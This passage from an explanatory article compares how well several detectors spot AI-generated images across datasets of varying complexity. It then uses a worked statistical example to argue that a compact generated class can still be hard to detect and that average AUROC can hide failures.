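| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.40 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.54 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.70 | 89.1% | 57.7% | 99.9% |
| Food101 (meals) | 0.75 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

Aczel and colleagues conclude that detection is easiest at medium complexity. They argue that the generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while the variety of complex images makes its mistakes harder to detect. The explanation for simple images is better supported than the one for complex images. The fine-tuned ResNet had no trouble with CIFAR-10 or Food101, so the generated images did contain detectable mistakes, which the smaller detectors missed. Colour may also matter, because the four simplest datasets are all greyscale, and OrganAMNIST, a complex greyscale dataset, was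 about as hard as they were.

On OrganAMNIST, a dataset of medical scans, all the detectors became very accurate when the images grew from 32 to 128 pixels across, while the generator's images became less faithful. This suggests that generated full-size photographs are far from the point where they can't be told from real ones. But each detector was trained on images from the same generator it was tested on, so these results don't measure accuracy on unseen generators.

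### Compact but in the wrong place

The datasets with the most convincing fakes were among the simplest. Their generated images presumably form a very compact class, but so do their real images, in the same region. Generated images can therefore be impossible to detect even when their class is compact and easy to sample.

The same problem arises when the real class is much wider. Suppose real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 3 on the only feature available, and the test has equal numbers of both classes:

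| Generated images | Real images inside a boundary holding 95% of generated ones | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 49% | 74% |
| Mean 10, standard deviation 3 | 8% | 95% |

The generated class in the second row is three times narrower than the one in the third, but much harder to detect. Compactness helps only to the extent that it keeps real images outside the boundary, and a displacement like the one Guo and colleagues measured can keep them out however wide the class is.

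An average can hide this failure. If a generator made only passport-style portraits that looked exactly like real ones, and one real photograph in ten were such a portrait, a boundary around the generated images would catch every fake. It would also flag every real portrait, because it would only separate portraits from other images, but its AUROC would still be 95%. A test that pairs each fake with a real image of the same subject, as REALIS does, would lower the AUROC to 50%.
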